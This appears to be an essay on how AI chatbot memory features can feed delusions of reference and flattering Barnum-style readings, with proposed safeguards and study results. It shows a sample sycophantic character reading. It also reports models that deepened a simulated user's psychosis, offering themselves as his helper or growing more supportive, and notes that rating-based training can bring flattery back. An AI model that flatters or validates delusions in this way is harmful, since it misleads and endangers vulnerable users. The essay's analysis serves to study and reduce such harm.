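Labeling the use of memory is easy when an answer mentions a stored fact and difficult when the fact only influences the wording. If the software puts the whole profile into every chat, developers can see what the model received but not what made it write "a sudden change at home" about a basil plant. A product could generate each answer twice, with and without the profile, and highlight the differences. This would roughly double the computation, and some differences would be random. A simpler and more accurate label would be "ChatGPT had these notes when it answered."

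Researchers could test whether labels showing which saved details a reply drew on help users by showing them to a random half of users and later asking everyone how the assistant knew the personal details it mentioned. Some users might find the labels unpleasant, since seeing private things they once told the assistant listed under a recipe would remind them how much the company has kept.

### Rewriting a flattering reading

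An assistant can also avoid writing like a psychic. Suppose the woman with the basil plant asks what ChatGPT knows about her that she doesn't know herself. Her profile records that her husband moved out in March, and that she has asked about rental deposits, basil and the fees for a bookkeeping course. A flattering answer might read:

> You're far stronger than you realize. Since your husband left, you've rebuilt a home on your own, and you still have tenderness to spare for a struggling plant. You see what people need before they do, though you can be hard on yourself. The bookkeeping course is no coincidence. You're becoming who you were meant to be.

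Only a small part of this comes from her profile.

| Claim | Basis | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband left | She mentioned it in March | Keep it and give the source |
| She rebuilt a home on her own | None; she asked about deposits | Drop it |
| She sees what people need | None; most people might agree | Drop it |
| She is hard on herself | None; 38 of Forer's 39 students accepted a similar line | Give the share |
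| The course is "no coincidence" | None; she asked about the fees | Return to her question |

The rewritten answer could be:

> I don't know anything about you that you don't already know. You told me in March that your husband had moved out. Since then you've asked about rental deposits, a basil plant and the fees for a bookkeeping course. You may be hard on yourself, but so are most people. In one class, 38 of 39 students said they were. I can't tell whether the course would suit you. If you tell me what you want from it, I can help you compare it with others.

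Neither answer tells her much by the earlier measure of novelty. This is obvious in the rewrite but harder to see in the original, which surrounds her own facts with praise that seems equally well informed. The rewrite also drops "no coincidence" and "meant to be", phrases that encourage her to look for a purpose behind ordinary events.

The rewrite is also duller, so users might give it fewer thumbs-up, and a company that trains on those ratings could gradually bring the flattery back. A model without data on how many people a statement fits may also invent a percentage. It should give a percentage only when it has a source, and otherwise write that the statement fits many people.

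Having an assistant decline to give character readings seems excessive, since the people in China who consult chatbots as fortune-tellers mostly enjoy the result and carry on as before. It would also frustrate a job applicant who wants help describing her strengths, though the assistant could ask her for examples from her work instead.

The downside of plain wording is better measured. In the British trial, people found cold, formal chatbots less engaging and less likeable than warm ones, but no less helpful. Cutting the praise wouldn't be enough by itself, because several of the most harmful replies to the fictional "Lee" contained none.

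### What users can check for themselves

Users can read, correct, or delete what an assistant has stored, or hold a chat that doesn't use it. Viewing the profile is the weakest of these checks because gaps in ChatGPT's summary make the profile harder to audit, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. A user who finds nothing about her marriage in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT has no information about it.

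Repeating a question is more informative. If a phrase in an answer strikes her as personal, she can ask the same question in five new chats with memory and five without, not counting the answer that first caught her eye. If memory makes no difference, the chance that the phrase appears in all five chats with memory and none of those without is at most 1 in 252. With three of each, the chance is at most 1 in 20.

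An invented profile can expose a Barnum statement, a remark that seems personal but fits almost anyone. Suppose an assistant tells a user she is stronger than she realizes. In a chat without memory, she could describe herself as a retired ferry captain with a bad knee and three grandsons, and ask for a character reading. If the assistant says the same thing about the captain, the remark wasn't specific to her. For a stricter test, a friend could collect one reading based on her real profile and three based on invented ones, remove the names and checkable facts, shuffle them, and ask her to pick her own. She would be right by chance one time in four.

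These checks suit people who still have doubts. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT is sending signals may take a missing phrase as proof that ChatGPT has noticed the test. They would do better to show the messages to a person they trust than to run more chats.

### Whether a warning helps

Assistants could also warn people about the Barnum effect, but the evidence that this would work is indirect. The classic experiments, such as the one with birth dates, varied what people believed about a particular text, not whether they knew about the effect. They suggest that telling readers a text is general makes it less appealing, though readers still find it fairly accurate, which is reasonable if it fits most people.

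A question beside a character reading, such as "How many of your friends would this also describe?", might work better than a notice that AI can make mistakes. Many people in Gustav Kuhn's audience still believed in the "psychic" after a general warning about the source, whereas Greene's students noticed how general a sketch was once someone asked them. A fair trial would compare the question with the notice, and include some accurate, specific readings to check that people hadn't just become suspicious of everything.

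### Replying to "this message was meant for me"

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* proposes that assistants look for signs of delusions of reference and change their tone and content in response. Assistants should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing an improbable belief, and encourage contact with trusted people or professionals. The article also recommends removing cues that suggest the assistant has special access to personal information.

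With a stored profile, the assistant does have access to personal information, which makes a truthful reply harder to write. If the woman asks whether the line about "a sudden change at home" was meant for her, a flat "no, I know nothing about you" would be false. She might then find the note about her husband in her profile and conclude that the assistant had been hiding something. "Yes, I wrote it for you" is true in a sense but could confirm the delusion. A better reply would separate the two:

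> I can see why that line upset you. I had a note that your husband moved out, and it may have affected my wording, though I can't tell for sure. It was advice about a plant. There is no hidden message in it, and nobody is using me to contact you. Have you been sleeping? Could you show this to someone you trust?

The assistant also has to notice when such a reply is necessary. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, has some mildly odd experiences, and slowly becomes psychotic. The AI becomes part of his delusions. Four psychology students rated the replies. The table shows seven of the models.

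| Model | First clear suggestion of a mental health problem | Days it advised a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem fairly early but never advised the user to step away, and instead offered itself as his helper. Four models, including the last two in the table, never recognized the problem, although their replies became more emotionally supportive as he got worse.

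Intervening earlier isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature medicalization. Many healthy people occasionally have ideas of reference, and an assistant that tells them all to stop and see a professional will annoy most of them and perhaps frighten a few. The study used one fixed script and one conversation per model, so the exact days could easily change in a second run. The models' context also included the earlier messages, which a memory feature might have reduced to a line or two.

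Regularly measuring a user's delusion-related language may help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that this language increased substantially less over a conversation when the AI's replies took account of a score for its current level. But a user can stop writing about a belief without giving it up, as the Danish patient did before his discharge.

### What clinicians propose

In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) say that memory features and sycophancy reinforce conviction. They base this on about 15 cases from case reports and the press, which can't separate the effect of memory from that of sycophancy. They want clinicians to ask patients routinely about AI use and to draw up a digital safety plan with each patient who uses it, rather than have patients give it up.

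*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail. The patient writes instructions for the assistant while well, ideally with a clinician. The instructions list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and include "permission for the AI to gently intervene if these patterns re-emerge". The patient can also write a message for the assistant to show at a bad moment, such as "You were this sure last time too. Ring your brother before you do anything." The proposal extends the advance statement, in which psychiatric patients record how they want others to treat them if they become ill. It also includes reflective check-ins and a procedure for escalating serious cases.

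The plan lets the patient choose the intervention, and a reminder in his own words may be easier to accept than a warning from a company. But it depends on the kind of memory that other safeguards restrict. Claude, for example, leaves health out of its memory unless the user opts in. Like any other stored fact, a list of delusional themes could also come up where it isn't relevant. A man who once believed he could predict the markets might get a gentle intervention when he asks about his pension. And a patient who is relapsing can delete the instructions. The preprint of *Delusions by design?* calls for urgent trials of these tools, designed with patients and clinicians.

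Dohnány and colleagues offer clinicians seven groups of questions, including whether the patient has customized the chatbot or "shared personal information that it remembers", whether it seems to understand the patient in ways that other people don't, and whether it has confirmed beliefs that others questioned. These cover the middle steps of the claim about memory well, but none is directly about hidden messages. A clinician could add, "Has anything the chatbot wrote seemed to have a second meaning, just for you?"

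They recommend that developers test models on simulated patients and make safeguards stricter when a classifier detects signs of vulnerability. They also want a central system for users, teachers and therapists to report harm, modeled on the British "yellow card" scheme for side effects of medicines. It could collect the cases that support groups and newspapers now find by chance. If the form included a question about whether memory was switched on, the reports would also help researchers investigate whether memory contributes to the harm, although reports alone can't show how often harm occurs.

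### What the companies have changed

OpenAI's published work has mostly focused on replies to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced responses falling short of the company's standards by 65–80%, a large improvement that still leaves 20–35% of the earlier failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time, from subtle or changing cues.

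OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have changed memory itself mostly by giving users more ways to see and edit what is stored. These controls help a person who wonders how an assistant knew something, but they do less for someone who doesn't wonder and so has no reason to open the settings.

### The argument for remembering more

OpenAI's May update points to the best objection to restricting memory, which is that an assistant that forgets earlier conversations can't detect that a user is getting worse. One message about a strange coincidence is little cause for concern, but ten in a month, sent at four in the morning, may be a serious warning sign.

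A calculation with invented figures shows how much it could help to check several chats per user. Suppose one user in 1,000 is becoming psychotic, and a detector flags 80% of those users' chats and 2% of everyone else's. If it checks one chat per user, only about 4% of the people it flags are ill. If it checks three and flags only people with at least two suspicious chats, that rises to about 43%, and it catches 90% of the ill users instead of 80%. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which they wouldn't be for a novelist whose chats about a conspiracy thriller trigger it every time.

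Nicholls and colleagues also found that, given a long history, the safer models they tested often used their existing relationship with Lee to make their intervention easier to accept. They took responsibility for having gone along with Lee's ideas earlier, so the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. An assistant without that history can't do this, and Lee could dismiss its objections as coming from a stranger. In the less safe models, though, the same history tended to make things worse, so more memory is an advantage only in a model that already handles delusions well.

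The objection also conflicts with the advice to keep grand beliefs out of the profile, since these may be the clearest signs of trouble. A company could resolve this by storing warning signs in a separate record that a safety system reads and the answering model never sees. The beliefs then couldn't affect an answer about an unrelated topic like basil, but the company would be keeping a file on its users' mental health. If it didn't tell them, a user's suspicion that the assistant was secretly recording his state of mind would be correct.
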